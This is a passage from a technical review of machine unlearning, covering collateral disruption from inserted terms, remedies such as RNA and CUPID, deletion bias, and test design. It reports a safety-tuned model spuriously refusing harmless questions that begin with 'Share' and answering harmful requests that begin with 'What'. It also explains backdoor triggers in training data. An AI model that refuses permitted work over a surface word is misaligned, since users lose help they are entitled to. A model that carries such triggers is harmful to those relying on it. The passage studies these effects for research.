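Unlearning probably accounts for some of the disruption. In the norovirus example, a model unlearned with gradient ascent and the penalty gave a flawed but recognisable statement of Euler's theorem when asked for it alone. When asked both questions, it produced runs of symbols and nothing about the theorem.

Hu and colleagues also wrote 50 questions that can't be split into two, such as how Tolkien's One Ring and Harry Potter's Elder Wand both reflect the corrupting influence of power. They used a language model to rate, from 1 to 5, how much correct information about *The Lord of the Rings* remained in each answer, and more than 80% of the answers scored below 3. One model just repeated the question over and over. These questions are more natural than paired questions, but it's less clear how a model that has forgotten only Harry Potter should answer them. The original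 model is again a doubtful standard, since it claimed that the One Ring was not a physical object.

### One wrong option replaced

The inserted-term test is easier to interpret, because each question has one correct answer and the change doesn't affect it. Thaker and colleagues introduced the test by replacing one randomly chosen wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", the virus that causes COVID-19. The term appears often in WMDP's forget data. They left out questions containing "except" or "not", where the new option might be correct. With the term inserted, the original model, Zephyr-7B, generally became more accurate, but the accuracy of the version unlearned with RMU fell by 28%. This probably means percentage points, since they describe the result as close to chance.

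Dang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on nine methods. Three are *representation methods*: RMU and two variants, Adaptive RMU and RSV, which set the size or position of the random target differently. The other six are *preference methods*, which each combine NPO, SimNPO or direct preference optimization (DPO) with one of two retain losses, KL or MSE. Both losses penalise changes in the model's output probabilities.

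| Model | Accuracy on MMLU | Accuracy with the inserted term |
|---|---|---|
| Original Zephyr-7B | 58.4% | 59.8% |
| RMU | 56.8% | 47.3% |
| Adaptive RMU | 56.7% | 43.3% |
| RSV | 56.6% | 48.8% |
| NPO with KL | 55.8% | 29.4% |
| NPO with MSE | 56.2% | 43.2% |
| DPO with KL | 53.7% | 40.8% |
| DPO with MSE | 53.5% | 24.9% |
| SimNPO with KL | 55.9% | 33.3% |
| SimNPO with MSE | 55.9% | 31.2% |

With four options, guessing gives 25%, so DPO with MSE did no better than chance.

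Dang and colleagues report that accuracy fell by an average of 23.3% for representation methods and 43.3% for preference methods, relative to the original model's accuracy. In percentage points, the average reductions in the table are about 13 and 26. For example, NPO with KL scored 29.4% where the original model scored 59.8%, a fall of about 30 points, or 51%.

These reductions also include any general damage from unlearning, because they compare the unlearned model with the original. A developer can remove that part by using four accuracies:

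$$\text{disruption}=\big(a_{\text{unlearned}}^{\text{plain}}-a_{\text{unlearned}}^{\text{term}}\big)-\big(a_{\text{original}}^{\text{plain}}-a_{\text{original}}^{\text{term}}\big)$$

For NPO with KL, this is (55.8 − 29.4) − (58.4 − 59.8), or 27.8 points. It averages about 12 points for representation methods and 23 for preference methods, so the inserted term causes most of the reduction.

Representation methods were more robust on average on Zephyr-7B, but results on other models don't support Dang and colleagues' conclusion that these methods are consistently more robust. On Mistral-7B, the inserted term lowered RMU's accuracy from 58.2% to 27.2% and that of NPO with KL from 56.5% to 31.4%. On Llama-3-8B, both methods lost between 25 and 28 points.

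### Why two studies disagree about preference methods

Hu and colleagues ran nearly the same test and found that preference methods were robust.

| | Dang and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Zephyr-7B | Zephyr-7B |
| Forget data | WMDP biology and cybersecurity | WMDP biology and cybersecurity |
| Change to each question | One wrong option replaced | One wrong option replaced |
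| Inserted term | "SARS-CoV-2" every time | Random choice from a list of frequent terms |
| RMU | 56.8% → 47.3% | 61.0% → 49.7% |
| NPO with KL | 55.8% → 29.4% | 57.6% → 59.5% |

Hu and colleagues found that inserting the terms changed the accuracy of gradient ascent, NPO without a penalty and SCRUB by less than a point. They also tested gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB on the other three subjects, where accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points and some scores rose by about 5. The Harry Potter results provide little evidence, because four of the five models scored only 26% to 28% before the change and their accuracy could hardly fall further.

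The disagreement also appears on WMDP, so the choice of subject can't explain it. Hu and colleagues suggest that their methods make the forgotten terms improbable, so the model is less likely to choose an option containing one. But models normally answer these questions with an option's letter rather than its text, and the same effect should have protected NPO in Dang and colleagues' test.

The choice of inserted term probably matters. Dang and colleagues took two-word phrases from the forget documents and found that those closest in meaning to their document did the most harm. A random choice from a long list would include weaker terms. However, the closest phrases also reduced NPO with KL to 25.2%, so "SARS-CoV-2" isn't the only term that makes it fail. It is also unclear which term the main test inserted, because the paper's appendix gives it as "SARS-CoV-19", which isn't the name of a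 virus.

Another possibility is that Hu and colleagues' models had unlearned less. Dang and colleagues report that weakly unlearned models suffer less disruption. But the model that Hu and colleagues trained using NPO with KL answered forget questions with a perplexity of 639, compared with 1.5 for the original model. Weak unlearning therefore seems unlikely, although a model can write badly and still choose the right letter in a multiple-choice test.

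I think differences in training are a likelier cause.

Models unlearned with RMU lost about 28 points in Thaker and colleagues' tests, 11 in Hu and colleagues' and 9.5 in Dang and colleagues', even though all three groups started from Zephyr-7B. Running each group's inserted terms on the other groups' unlearned models could show whether the terms or the models explain the difference. Meanwhile, a developer should test the model they plan to release with several terms, including those closest in meaning to the forget documents.

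### The forgotten term as a backdoor trigger

In a *backdoor attack*, an attacker adds poisoned examples to a model's training data so that a trigger, such as an odd word, produces an output of the attacker's choice. The model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger. Dang and colleagues argue that unlearning creates a backdoor by accident.

The comparison with a backdoor attack is clearest for RMU. The forget set corresponds to the poisoned examples, the forget tokens to the triggers, and RMU's random vector, scaled by a constant $c$, to the target output. The loss doesn't restrict the effect to dangerous questions, so "SARS-CoV-2" can cause the same disturbance in a question about algebra.

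If this account is right, a larger $c$ should cause more disruption. Dang and colleagues trained models with several values of $c$ and found that accuracy on the altered questions tended to fall as $c$ rose. This is good evidence that the strength of the forget training matters, though an unwanted negative weight, as in the three-weight model, could produce a similar pattern.

Preference methods have no random vector, so Dang and colleagues need another argument to include them. Suppose $\mathbf{z}$ is the representation of a forget example, and someone adds small random noise $\mathbf{v}$ with mean 0 and variance $\mu$ in each coordinate. The expected loss is then approximately

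$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{v})\big]\approx\ell(\mathbf{z})+\frac{\mu}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$, the sum of its diagonal entries, measures the overall curvature. If the loss curves upwards, noise increases it. Preference methods also increase the loss on forget examples, so Dang and colleagues treat the two approaches as effectively equivalent.

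This doesn't follow, because there are many ways to increase a loss without adding noise. The conclusion does have some experimental support, since in models from both groups the layer tested had become less sensitive to added noise than in the original model. But the backdoor account is still much better established for RMU than for preference methods.

### Adding noise to the retain examples

Dang and colleagues' remedy is *random noise augmentation* (RNA), which changes only the retain part of the training:

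1. Pass a retain example through the frozen original model.
2. At one layer, the seventh in the main experiments, add a random vector to the representation. Each coordinate has mean 0 and variance $\nu$.
3. For a preference method, run the remaining layers on the altered representation to get a noisy output.
4. Train the unlearned copy to match the noisy representation or output, in place of the clean one.
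5. Draw new noise for the next example, and leave the forget loss as it was.

The idea is to blur the boundary between normal representations and those that contain a trigger, so that a forgotten term has less effect. It is unclear why this should work for RMU. If $\mathbf{z}$ is now the copy's representation of a retain example, $\mathbf{z}_{\text{ref}}$ the original model's and $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ the noise, the expected retain loss is

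$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\mathbf{z}-(\mathbf{z}_{\text{ref}}+\boldsymbol{\delta})\rVert^2=\lVert\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{z}_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2+d\nu$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates. The last term doesn't depend on the copy's parameters, so on average the noise doesn't change the direction of training. It makes individual steps more random, which may lead to a different final model, but the backdoor account doesn't explain why that model should be more robust.

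### What the theorem establishes

Dang and colleagues also offer a theorem in support of the method. It concerns the change in the model's loss when a forgotten term appears in a harmless question. They say that an RNA model *rejects* the term's effect if this change is zero or has the opposite sign to the change in the ordinary unlearned model. For example, the term might raise the loss in the ordinary model but lower it in the RNA model. They give the probability of rejection as approximately

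$$P=\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\left(\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu}}\;\frac{1}{1+r}\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the variance of the disturbance that the forgotten term causes, and $\nu$ is the variance of the training noise. $r$ is the ratio of the loss gradient's size with the term present to its size without it.

The paper says that rejection occurs "with high probability", but this formula can't give more than one half, because the arctangent of a positive number is positive. If the two variances are equal and the gradients have equal size, then $r=1$ and

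$$P=\frac12-\frac{\arctan(0.5)}{\pi}\approx0.35$$

Even if the training noise has 100 times the variance of the disturbance, the probability is only about 0.48.

The proof also mistakenly adds the standard deviations of two independent random quantities instead of their variances. Correcting this replaces $1+r$ with $\sqrt{1+r^2}$ and lowers the probability in the example from 0.35 to about 0.30.

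A bigger problem is that the theorem assumes the finished RNA model adds fresh noise to its representations, while the algorithm adds noise only to the frozen model during training. Even if the finished model did add such noise, the average effect of the forgotten term would stay the same under the proof's own approximation. The effect would only vary more, sometimes enough to change sign. The theorem therefore gives no good reason to expect RNA to work, and the case for RNA depends on the experiments.

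### How well the noise works in practice

Dang and colleagues measure success by the *recovery rate*, the share of the lost accuracy that RNA restores:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{a_{\text{RNA}}-a_{\text{unlearned}}}{a_{\text{original}}-a_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

On questions with the inserted term, the original model scored 59.8%. Unlearning with NPO with KL lowered accuracy to 29.4%, and adding RNA raised it to 48.0%, recovering about 61% of the loss. Recovery averaged 66.3% for representation methods and 51.7% for preference methods. In the table, lower accuracy on WMDP means better forgetting, and the original model scored 54.4%.

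| Method | Inserted-term accuracy, without → with RNA | WMDP accuracy, without → with RNA |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 47.3% → 52.3% | 28.2% → 29.8% |
| Adaptive RMU | 43.3% → 56.6% | 28.6% → 30.0% |
| RSV | 48.8% → 56.4% | 28.4% → 29.6% |
| NPO with KL | 29.4% → 48.0% | 27.2% → 27.7% |
| NPO with MSE | 43.2% → 46.3% | 26.2% → 28.8% |
| DPO with KL | 40.8% → 47.1% | 27.1% → 28.2% |
| DPO with MSE | 24.9% → 56.0% | 25.9% → 29.2% |
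| SimNPO with KL | 33.3% → 41.9% | 26.8% → 27.6% |
| SimNPO with MSE | 31.2% → 52.5% | 27.1% → 28.7% |

RNA helped every method and changed accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions by less than a point. It also helped on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, raising accuracy with the inserted term by 13 to 22 points. On Llama-3-8B with RMU, accuracy on college biology rose from 34.7% to 60.4%. This matters for co-occurring concepts because harmless biology questions are likely to share vocabulary with the forget set even when no one inserts it.

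Some of the improvement could come from weaker forgetting, since accuracy on WMDP rose slightly for all nine methods. A high score on the questions with the inserted term can be misleading if the model has forgotten little. With *dropout*, which randomly switches off some activations during training, NPO with MSE scored 58.7% on these questions, almost as high as the original model, but it also scored 51.9% on WMDP, so it had forgotten very little. Weaker forgetting is unlikely to explain all of RNA's benefit, however, because for NPO with KL, accuracy with the inserted term rose by almost 19 points while accuracy on WMDP rose by only half a point.

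The published gains may be somewhat overstated, because Dang and colleagues tried many noise levels for each method and reported the best result. Too much noise lowered accuracy again, so a developer would need to repeat this search, preferably using one set of inserted terms to choose the noise level and another to test it. RNA also did not help RMU when the inserted terms were phrases of 2 to 16 words.

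Models trained with RNA also relearned the forgotten material faster from a few forget examples, and they generally recovered more of it after training on ordinary Wikipedia text. This matters most for developers who release a model's weights, since anyone can then train the model further.

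## When the data already tie a class to an irrelevant attribute

Unlearning can disrupt unrelated answers, and it can also remove the wrong attribute. For example, a classifier trained to forget waterbirds may mainly stop relying on the water behind them.

### How a class can survive its own unlearning

This invented classifier adds up two weighted inputs and labels the image "waterbird" if the total is above zero. The first input is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The second is 2 for a water background and −2 for a land background, because the background fills more of the picture. After training on biased data, the weights are 1 for the bird and 1.5 for the background.

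The developer trains the classifier to lower its score for a typical forget example, a waterbird on water. As in the three-weight model, each weight changes in proportion to its input, so the background weight falls twice as fast as the bird weight. The last column gives the scores once the weights reach 0.3 and 0.1.

| Picture | Score before unlearning | Score during unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 4 | 0.5 |
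| Waterbird on land | −2 | 0.1 |
| Landbird on land | −4 | −0.5 |
| Landbird on water | 2 | −0.1 |

Although the score for the forget example has fallen from 4 to 0.5, the classifier now gets all four pictures right, including the waterbird on land that it used to miss. With a little more training, the score for waterbirds on water drops below zero, but the classifier still recognises waterbirds on land.

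Kwon and colleagues call this failure *shortcut unlearning* and looked for it in three image datasets. Waterbirds pairs types of bird with backgrounds, BAR pairs actions with places, and Biased NICO++ pairs animals with settings, such as lizards with rocks. They state that 99.5% of the training images have the usual background for their class, though their Waterbirds results are consistent only with a share of about 95%. Half of the test images have the usual background. They trained a ResNet-50 classifier on each dataset and then tried to make it forget one class.

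Their evidence for the failure comes from gradient ascent. The loss on forget examples with the usual background stayed well below the loss on those with an unusual one, so unlearning worked least well on the pictures that had been easiest to learn. Accuracy on the forgotten class rose for pictures with unusual backgrounds. A simple classifier trained on the model's representations also became worse at identifying the background, which suggests that unlearning had removed some of the background cue. Kwon and colleagues give no exact figures for the last two findings.

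Their main results fit this account less well. For each method, they report the accuracy on the forgotten class, the accuracy gap between the two kinds of background, and the higher of those two accuracies. The table uses these figures to work out both accuracies on the training pictures for gradient ascent and for CUPID, the method that Kwon and colleagues propose.

| Dataset | Gradient ascent, usual background | Gradient ascent, unusual background | CUPID, usual background | CUPID, unusual background |
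|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 36.4% | 7.2% | 7.3% | 0% |
| BAR | 58.9% | 2.3% | 7.7% | 0% |
| Biased NICO++ | 22.4% | 7.3% | 7.8% | 0.1% |

After unlearning with any of the eight methods, on all three datasets, the models still recognise many pictures with the usual background and few of the others. If unlearning had removed mainly the background cue, they should do better on unusual backgrounds. Heatmaps of the regions that influence the models' answers also show that most existing methods leave the models responding to the background.

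The results therefore support the claim that pictures with the usual background are hard to forget. The rise in accuracy on unusual backgrounds may be temporary, or it may be a small rise from a very low start. Either way, a single overall accuracy for the forgotten class hides the difference between usual and unusual backgrounds, so developers should measure accuracy on each separately, before and after unlearning.

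### How CUPID separates the class from the background

CUPID is designed to find the forget examples that the model recognises by the object itself and to concentrate unlearning on the parameters those examples use. It doesn't need a retain set or labels for the background.

The method starts from the idea that the model's loss is flat around examples it learned through an easy shortcut and sharp around the others. To measure sharpness for a picture $x$, CUPID moves the parameters a small distance $\eta$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and records the rise:

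$$\omega(x)=L\!\left(\theta+\eta\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta,x)}{\lVert\nabla L(\theta,x)\rVert},\,x\right)-L(\theta,x)$$

For a small step, this is roughly $\eta$ times the length of the gradient. The measure therefore mostly selects pictures that would still change the model a lot in training, whatever the curvature of the loss. The rest of the method has three steps:

1. Put the sharpest 5% of the forget examples in a "causal" set and the rest in a "bias" set.
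2. For each parameter $\theta_i$, estimate how much the loss on the causal set would rise if the parameter were zero. The estimate is $\frac12\theta_i^2H_{ii}$, where $H_{ii}$ is the curvature of the loss in that parameter. The half of the parameters with the highest values form the causal pathway, and the others form the bias pathway.
3. Split the gradient for the whole forget set into the part that points along the causal set's average gradient and the remainder. Use the first part, weighted by sharpness, to change the causal pathway, and the remainder to change the bias pathway.

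The split is less clean than the names "causal" and "bias" suggest. If only 0.5% of the forget examples have an unusual background, the sharpest 5% must contain at least nine ordinary examples for every unusual one. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the split is impure but argue that it only has to separate examples that the model processes differently. They found that using the sharpest 5% worked better than using a smaller, purer set.

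The table shows how often each model still recognised the forgotten class in the balanced test pictures.

| Method | Waterbirds | BAR | Biased NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient ascent | 23.5% | 30.3% | 28.0% |
| Random labels | 9.3% | 36.4% | 25.6% |
| SalUn | 15.1% | 54.0% | 50.9% |
| DELETE | 8.7% | 34.4% | 23.0% |
| CUPID | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.3% |

CUPID's advantage is large on BAR and Biased NICO++ but small on Waterbirds. Waterbirds is also the weakest test, because it has only two classes. A model that labels every picture as the retained class would forget the other class perfectly and score 100% on the retained one.

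CUPID forgot more, but it also had the lowest accuracy of all the methods on the retained classes. It scored 88.2% on BAR, compared with 93.8% for the retrained reference, and 73.6% on Biased NICO++, compared with 77.9%. Every method ran for one pass through the data at the same learning rate, so some of the others might have forgotten more with settings chosen for them.

Kwon and colleagues also added CUPID's parts one at a time on the Waterbirds training pictures. Splitting the forget set by sharpness is unsafe on its own because, while it reduced accuracy on the forgotten class from 35.0% to 20.4%, it also lowered accuracy on the retained class from 99.8% to 91.3%. Separating the parameters as well brought accuracy on the retained class back to 99.5% and reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 14.6%. Giving each pathway its own gradient reduced accuracy on the forgotten class further,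 to 6.9%.

### When exact deletion strengthens a correlation

Even perfect unlearning can make a model more biased. Suppose the training data contain 100 doctors and 100 people with other jobs, and each group is half men and half women. Forty of the female doctors then ask for their data to be deleted. Men now make up 50 of the 60 remaining doctors, so their share has risen from 50% to 83%.

Half of the men in the data are still doctors, but only 10 of the 60 women are. A model retrained perfectly on the remaining data can therefore use a person's sex to predict their job, although the two were unrelated in the original data. Comparing an unlearned model with the retrained reference won't reveal the problem, since the reference has the same bias.

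Deletion requests are unlikely to be spread evenly across groups. De Min, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Group-robust Machine Unlearning*, cite evidence that wealthier and more educated people are more likely to make them. They tested how uneven requests affect a hair-colour classifier, using a set of celebrity photographs called CelebA. They removed up to 90% of the pictures of blond men and of women who weren't blonde.

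The share of blond men in the data fell from 0.8% to 0.1%, and the model's accuracy on them fell by about 20%. The share of non-blonde women fell from 44% to 7%, with little effect on accuracy. De Min and colleagues saw accuracy on blond men fall after exact retraining as well as after three approximate methods, so faulty unlearning can't be the whole explanation.

Both reduced groups are exceptions to the pattern that blond people are women and other people are men. About 55% of the pictures fitted this pattern before the deletion, and about 93% did afterwards. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this stronger correlation from the effect of the shortage of blond men, and both probably contributed.

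De Min and colleagues' remedy is to retrain with different sampling weights. If a group made up a share $\nu_{\text{tr}}$ of the original data and $\nu_{\text{r}}$ of the remaining data, each remaining member gets a weight proportional to

$$\alpha=\frac{\nu_{\text{tr}}}{\nu_{\text{r}}}$$

In the invented example, female doctors fell from 25% of the original data to 6.25% of the remaining data, so their weight is 4. Male doctors rose from 25% to 31.25%, so their weight is 0.8. Training therefore draws each remaining female doctor five times as often as each male doctor, which restores the original balance without using any deleted records.

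On CelebA, De Min and colleagues measured how closely accuracy on each group matched the original model's, with 100 as a perfect match. Ordinary retraining scored 93.8 and reweighted retraining 99.3. But reweighting can't restore the variety of the deleted examples, and drawing ten people's records so often could make a model memorise them. Reweighting also requires the developer to know which group each example belongs to.

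For developers who can't retrain, De Min and colleagues propose an approximate method, MIU. It uses the *mutual information* between the model's features and the group labels, which measures how much the features reveal about group membership. MIU reduces this mutual information on the forget set and keeps it close to its original value on the remaining data. They report that MIU preserved group accuracy better than three existing methods on CelebA, Waterbirds and FairFace.

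With either method, the goal is to remove the deleted records' influence while keeping the model's performance on each group, rather than to match a model retrained in the ordinary way. Before deleting a batch of records, a developer can count how many of the remaining records would have each combination of class and attribute, and consider reweighting if the balance would change.

### Unlearning as a cure for spurious correlations

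Developers can also use unlearning to remove the unwanted link itself, but a badly chosen forget set brings back the original ambiguity. In *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Aylapuram, Elluru and Agarwal (2025) put a red patch on half of the bird pictures in a training set and used the patched birds as the forget set. Each forget example contains both a bird and a patch, so nothing in it indicates which the model should lose. They still report that unlearning reduced bias by up to 30% on this task, and by up to 97% for a smile detector that had learned to associate smiling with women.

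PURGE, the method in *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models*, avoids this ambiguity by showing the background without the object. One version masks out the object. Another finds pictures with a typical background cue but without the object, and uses pictures with the object but little of the cue as the retain set. In the three-weight model, this corresponds to a forget example that contains only the target.

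On test pictures without the object, LLaVA-1.6-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures, wrongly reported the object 56% to 65% of the time. After PURGE, it did so 12% to 23% of the time. On Waterbirds, PURGE raised CLIP's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background from 44.9% to 79.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 77.1%, so unlearning added little on this measure. However, PURGE kept average accuracy at 90.9%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 81.3%. The researchers don't claim to have shown what caused the original associations.

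#### A word that triggers refusals

Safety training can create a spurious link between a harmless word and a refusal. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, found such links in models that answer questions about pictures. Developers often make these models safer by fine-tuning them on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless questions paired with answers. In VLGuard, a dataset widely used for this, over 80% of the harmless questions begin with "what", and only harmful requests begin with "share".

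Chen and colleagues rewrote harmless questions to begin with "Share" and counted how often LLaVA-1.5-7B refused them. They compared ordinary safety fine-tuning with NPO and RMU, which they adapted to treat the harmful material as a forget set.

| Model | Refusals, original questions | Refusals, questions beginning with "Share" |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Fine-tuned to refuse | 4.5% | 91.8% |
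| NPO | 2.5% | 11.7% |
| RMU | 1.3% | 7.6% |

Fine-tuning had taught the model to associate certain first words with refusal. When Chen and colleagues masked "Share", the model became less likely to refuse. Because of this link, the fine-tuned model also often answered harmful requests that began with "What". Unlearning reduced both problems. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the unlearning losses, which don't train the model to produce refusals and so make it less likely to associate refusals with particular words.

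But a low refusal rate doesn't show that the model answers harmless questions well. The RMU model refused only 4.8% of harmful requests and gave irrelevant answers to 94.0%. The word "share" still appears only in the forget set, so RMU could link it to an irrelevant answer instead of a refusal, much as "SARS-CoV-2" disrupted answers to unrelated questions. The test with "Share" would miss this because it counts only refusals.

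RMU lowered accuracy by less than 2 points on each of four general tests of questions about pictures. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but the questions in these tests didn't have the word "Share" added. Checking whether the answers to the rewritten questions are relevant would show whether unlearning removed the shortcut or only changed its output.

### Disabled or only suppressed

A model can stop making a mistake while keeping the association that caused it. Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, describe a way to check a classifier for this. They strengthen the irrelevant attribute inside the model's representations and see whether the model's own final layer starts to rely on it again. The test has three steps:

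1. *Find.* Among pictures of one class, such as waterbirds, compare the average representation of those on water with the average of those on land. The difference gives the direction of the background within that class. To avoid confusing background with type of bird, first remove half of the part that lies along the direction separating the two classes.
2. *Gate.* Keep the direction only if it clearly separates the two backgrounds and there are at least 20 examples of each.
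3. *Restore.* Strengthen each test picture's component along that direction and pass the result to the unchanged final layer.

If $h$ is the picture's representation, $\mu_c$ the average for its class and $u_c$ the direction, written as a vector of length 1, the last step computes

$$h'=h+\beta\,u_cu_c^\top(h-\mu_c)$$

With the default $\beta=2$, the component along $u_c$ becomes three times as large. For example, if the representation of a waterbird on land lies 1 unit from its class average in the direction of land, it moves to 3 units, and the rest of the representation doesn't change.

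Lu and Ji applied the test to classifiers trained on Waterbirds, CelebA and SpuCoDogs. In SpuCoDogs, small dogs usually appear indoors and big dogs outdoors. They adapted four unlearning methods to make the attribute harder to predict within each class, instead of making the model forget a class. They also included GroupDRO in the comparison, which gives more weight in training to the groups where the model does worst.

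The table gives the results for SpuCoDogs. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the combination of dog and background that the model classifies least accurately. A *shortcut error* occurs when the model classifies a picture with an unusual background according to that background.

| Model | Worst-group accuracy, before → after restoration | Shortcut errors, before → after restoration |
|---|---|---|
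| Ordinary training | 33.4% → 2.0% | 65.7% → 97.7% |
| Retrained on balanced data | 77.4% → 75.2% | 13.2% → 3.2% |
| GroupDRO | 85.6% → 74.8% | 12.3% → 8.0% |
| Adapted NegGrad+ | 70.6% → 34.4% | 26.8% → 61.2% |
| Adapted SCRUB | 55.8% → 10.0% | 44.2% → 88.6% |
| Adapted SalUn | 68.0% → 23.6% | 29.6% → 69.9% |
| Adapted SSD | 64.6% → 43.6% | 31.8% → 52.3% |

Before restoration, all four unlearning methods seem to have reduced the bias considerably. Afterwards, the NegGrad+ model does about as badly as the ordinary model did at the start, and the SCRUB and SalUn models do worse. The model retrained on balanced data does much better, so strengthening the attribute doesn't make every classifier fail.

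Lu and Ji also trained simple classifiers to predict the background from the models' representations. On SpuCoDogs, these were right 95.1% of the time for the ordinary model and 95.2% on average for the models meant to reduce the bias. The representations therefore still contained information about the background after unlearning. Kwon and colleagues found that the background became harder to predict, but they had unlearned a whole class instead of the association.

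A model can encode the background without using it, so Lu and Ji need the restoration test. When the test used random directions instead of the background direction, worst-group accuracy barely fell. On Waterbirds and SpuCoDogs, the direction that separates the classes lowered accuracy about as much as the background direction did, but it hardly increased shortcut errors. The rise in shortcut errors is therefore better evidence of a restored association than the fall in accuracy.

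The size of the effect also depends on the settings. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 32.2 points at $\beta=2$ but by 4.2 points at $\beta=0.25$. When Lu and Ji removed the whole class direction in the first step instead of half of it, accuracy fell by 1.9 points at $\beta=2$. A developer should therefore compare a model with others tested with the same settings, ideally including one trained on balanced data.

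Some of the published figures are inconsistent. For DFR, a method that retrains only the final layer, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds falls from 81.3% to 72.1%, while shortcut errors rise from 17.2% to 55.4%. With only two classes, every error on an unusual background is a shortcut error, so average accuracy on those pictures would be 44.6%. Worst-group accuracy can't be higher than that average, yet it is reported as 72.1%. The inconsistency casts doubt on Lu and Ji's suggestion that DFR often disconnects the final layer from the background.

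They also used the test to repair the NegGrad+ version of a model, retraining its final layer on both normal and strengthened representations. This leaves the association in the representations and only trains the final layer not to use it. On SpuCoDogs, worst-group accuracy after restoration rose from 34.4% to 74.8%, and ordinary worst-group accuracy rose from 70.6% to 79.2%. But on CelebA, ordinary worst-group accuracy fell from 81.8% to 50.6%.

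Passing the test doesn't prove that an association is gone, because a more complex change to the representations might still bring it back. The test also requires examples labeled with both the class and the attribute. Lu and Ji tried it only on image classifiers, so PURGE and the safety unlearning in *Safety Mirage* may suppress their associations without disabling them.

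## Telling co-occurrence effects from other damage

Suppose a developer makes a language model forget nerve agents, using the forget set from the earlier example, in which many reports on the Salisbury poisoning mention the city's cathedral. Afterwards the model answers fewer questions about the cathedral correctly. The drop could be due to co-occurrence, the obvious explanation, or to at least four other causes, each of which would affect the model's answers to other questions differently.

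If co-occurrence caused the damage, scores should fall more on questions about Salisbury Cathedral than on questions about Winchester Cathedral, a similar subject that seldom appears in reports on nerve agents. If similarity caused it, scores should fall about equally for the two cathedrals and further for pesticides, some of which are chemically close to nerve agents. If the damage depends on the wording of the forget questions, as Chang and Lee found for similar syntax, it should affect any question with that wording, whatever its subject. General damage should also lower scores on unrelated subjects, such as the rules of tennis. If the test is faulty, the drop should shrink or disappear when the developer asks for the same facts in another format.

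### A matched control

Several of these causes can act at once, so the developer needs to estimate how much each contributes. They can test the model on three subjects before and after unlearning: the co-occurring concept, a control that is equally similar to the target but rarely appears with it, and an unrelated subject. The questions should all have the same format, and none should name the target, since the name alone can disrupt an answer. The accuracies below are invented.

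| Subject | Relation to the target | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salisbury Cathedral | Often appears with it | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Winchester Cathedral | Equally similar, but rarely appears with it | 90% | 82% | 8 points |
| Rules of tennis | None | 90% | 87% | 3 points |

The 3 points lost on tennis are an estimate of general damage. Winchester lost 5 points more than tennis, which similarity could explain. Salisbury lost another 22 on top of that:

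$$\text{excess}=(90-60)-(90-82)=22$$

With 200 independent prompts in each cell (one subject, before or after unlearning), the 95% interval extends this far on either side of the excess:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1+0.6\times0.4+0.9\times0.1+0.82\times0.18}{200}}\approx0.10$$

The excess therefore lies between about 12 and 32 points and is unlikely to be due to chance. The 5-point estimate for similarity has an interval of about 9 points either way, so we can't tell from these data whether similarity did any damage. Narrowing that interval to 5 points either way would take nearly 700 prompts per cell. Asking the same questions before and after unlearning takes fewer prompts. If unlearning never corrects wrong answers, this pairing reduces the interval for the excess to about 7 points either way.

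Two hundred prompts that reword the same ten facts are not independent. The interval also applies only to these two cathedrals, and another pair might give a very different result. AdvUnlearn's CARE scores, for instance, varied widely from one co-occurring concept to the next. Testing twenty pairs of concepts with ten questions each is therefore better than testing one pair with 200, provided the developer calculates the interval from the variation between pairs.

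The excess includes the effect of any other difference between the concept and its control. Facts about Salisbury Cathedral may be easier to disturb if the training data mention it much less often than Winchester. Some of the loss may also be legitimate, because the forgotten reports could have been the model's only source for a few facts about the cathedral. The developer can avoid counting this loss as damage by asking only about facts that other documents state, or by comparing the model with a retrained reference if one exists.

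#### Choosing the control

The hardest decision is how to measure "equally similar". A model trained on text that often mentions two things together may represent them in similar ways. If the developer picks a control by its distance from the target in the model's own representations, the comparison removes part of the effect it is supposed to measure. A separate text-embedding model, such as the one Su and colleagues used, may have the same problem, since it also learned from text in which the two things occur together. It's safer to match by kind, such as one cathedral with another, or by people's ratings of similarity. The developer can then use counts like those in Shah and colleagues' co-mention graph to check that the control rarely appears with the target.

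The control may also be damaged because it resembles the co-occurring concept. If damage to Salisbury Cathedral spreads to Winchester, the 22-point excess is an underestimate. A second control less like Salisbury Cathedral, such as a castle, would help reveal this.

The same design works for images. A developer could investigate why MACE made a model worse at generating stars when it removed Van Gogh's style by running the same test on rainbows, which Van Gogh seldom painted. If the model's ability to generate rainbows fell almost as much, co-occurrence would not be the main cause. There is no suitable control for nudity and people, because every picture of a nude person contains a person.

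### Setting the co-occurrence rate by experiment

Even a carefully chosen control can differ from the co-occurring concept in ways that nobody noticed. A stronger experiment trains small models from scratch on invented facts, so that the experimenter decides which facts appear together:

1. Invent some target facts and several hundred harmless facts about invented towns.
2. Assign each town at random to a co-occurrence rate of 0%, 25%, 50% or 75%. This is the share of the texts about the town that also state a target fact. Keep the total number of texts the same for every town.
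3. Train several models from different random starting points. For each one, also train a reference on the same texts with the target facts removed.
4. Unlearn the target facts, and compare the collateral forgetting at the four rates.

Random assignment makes the four groups of towns alike, on average, in frequency, wording and similarity to the target. If damage rises steadily with the co-occurrence rate, co-occurrence must be the cause.

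The experimenter can also vary the forget text, which separates damage through the forget examples from damage through links learned in the original training.

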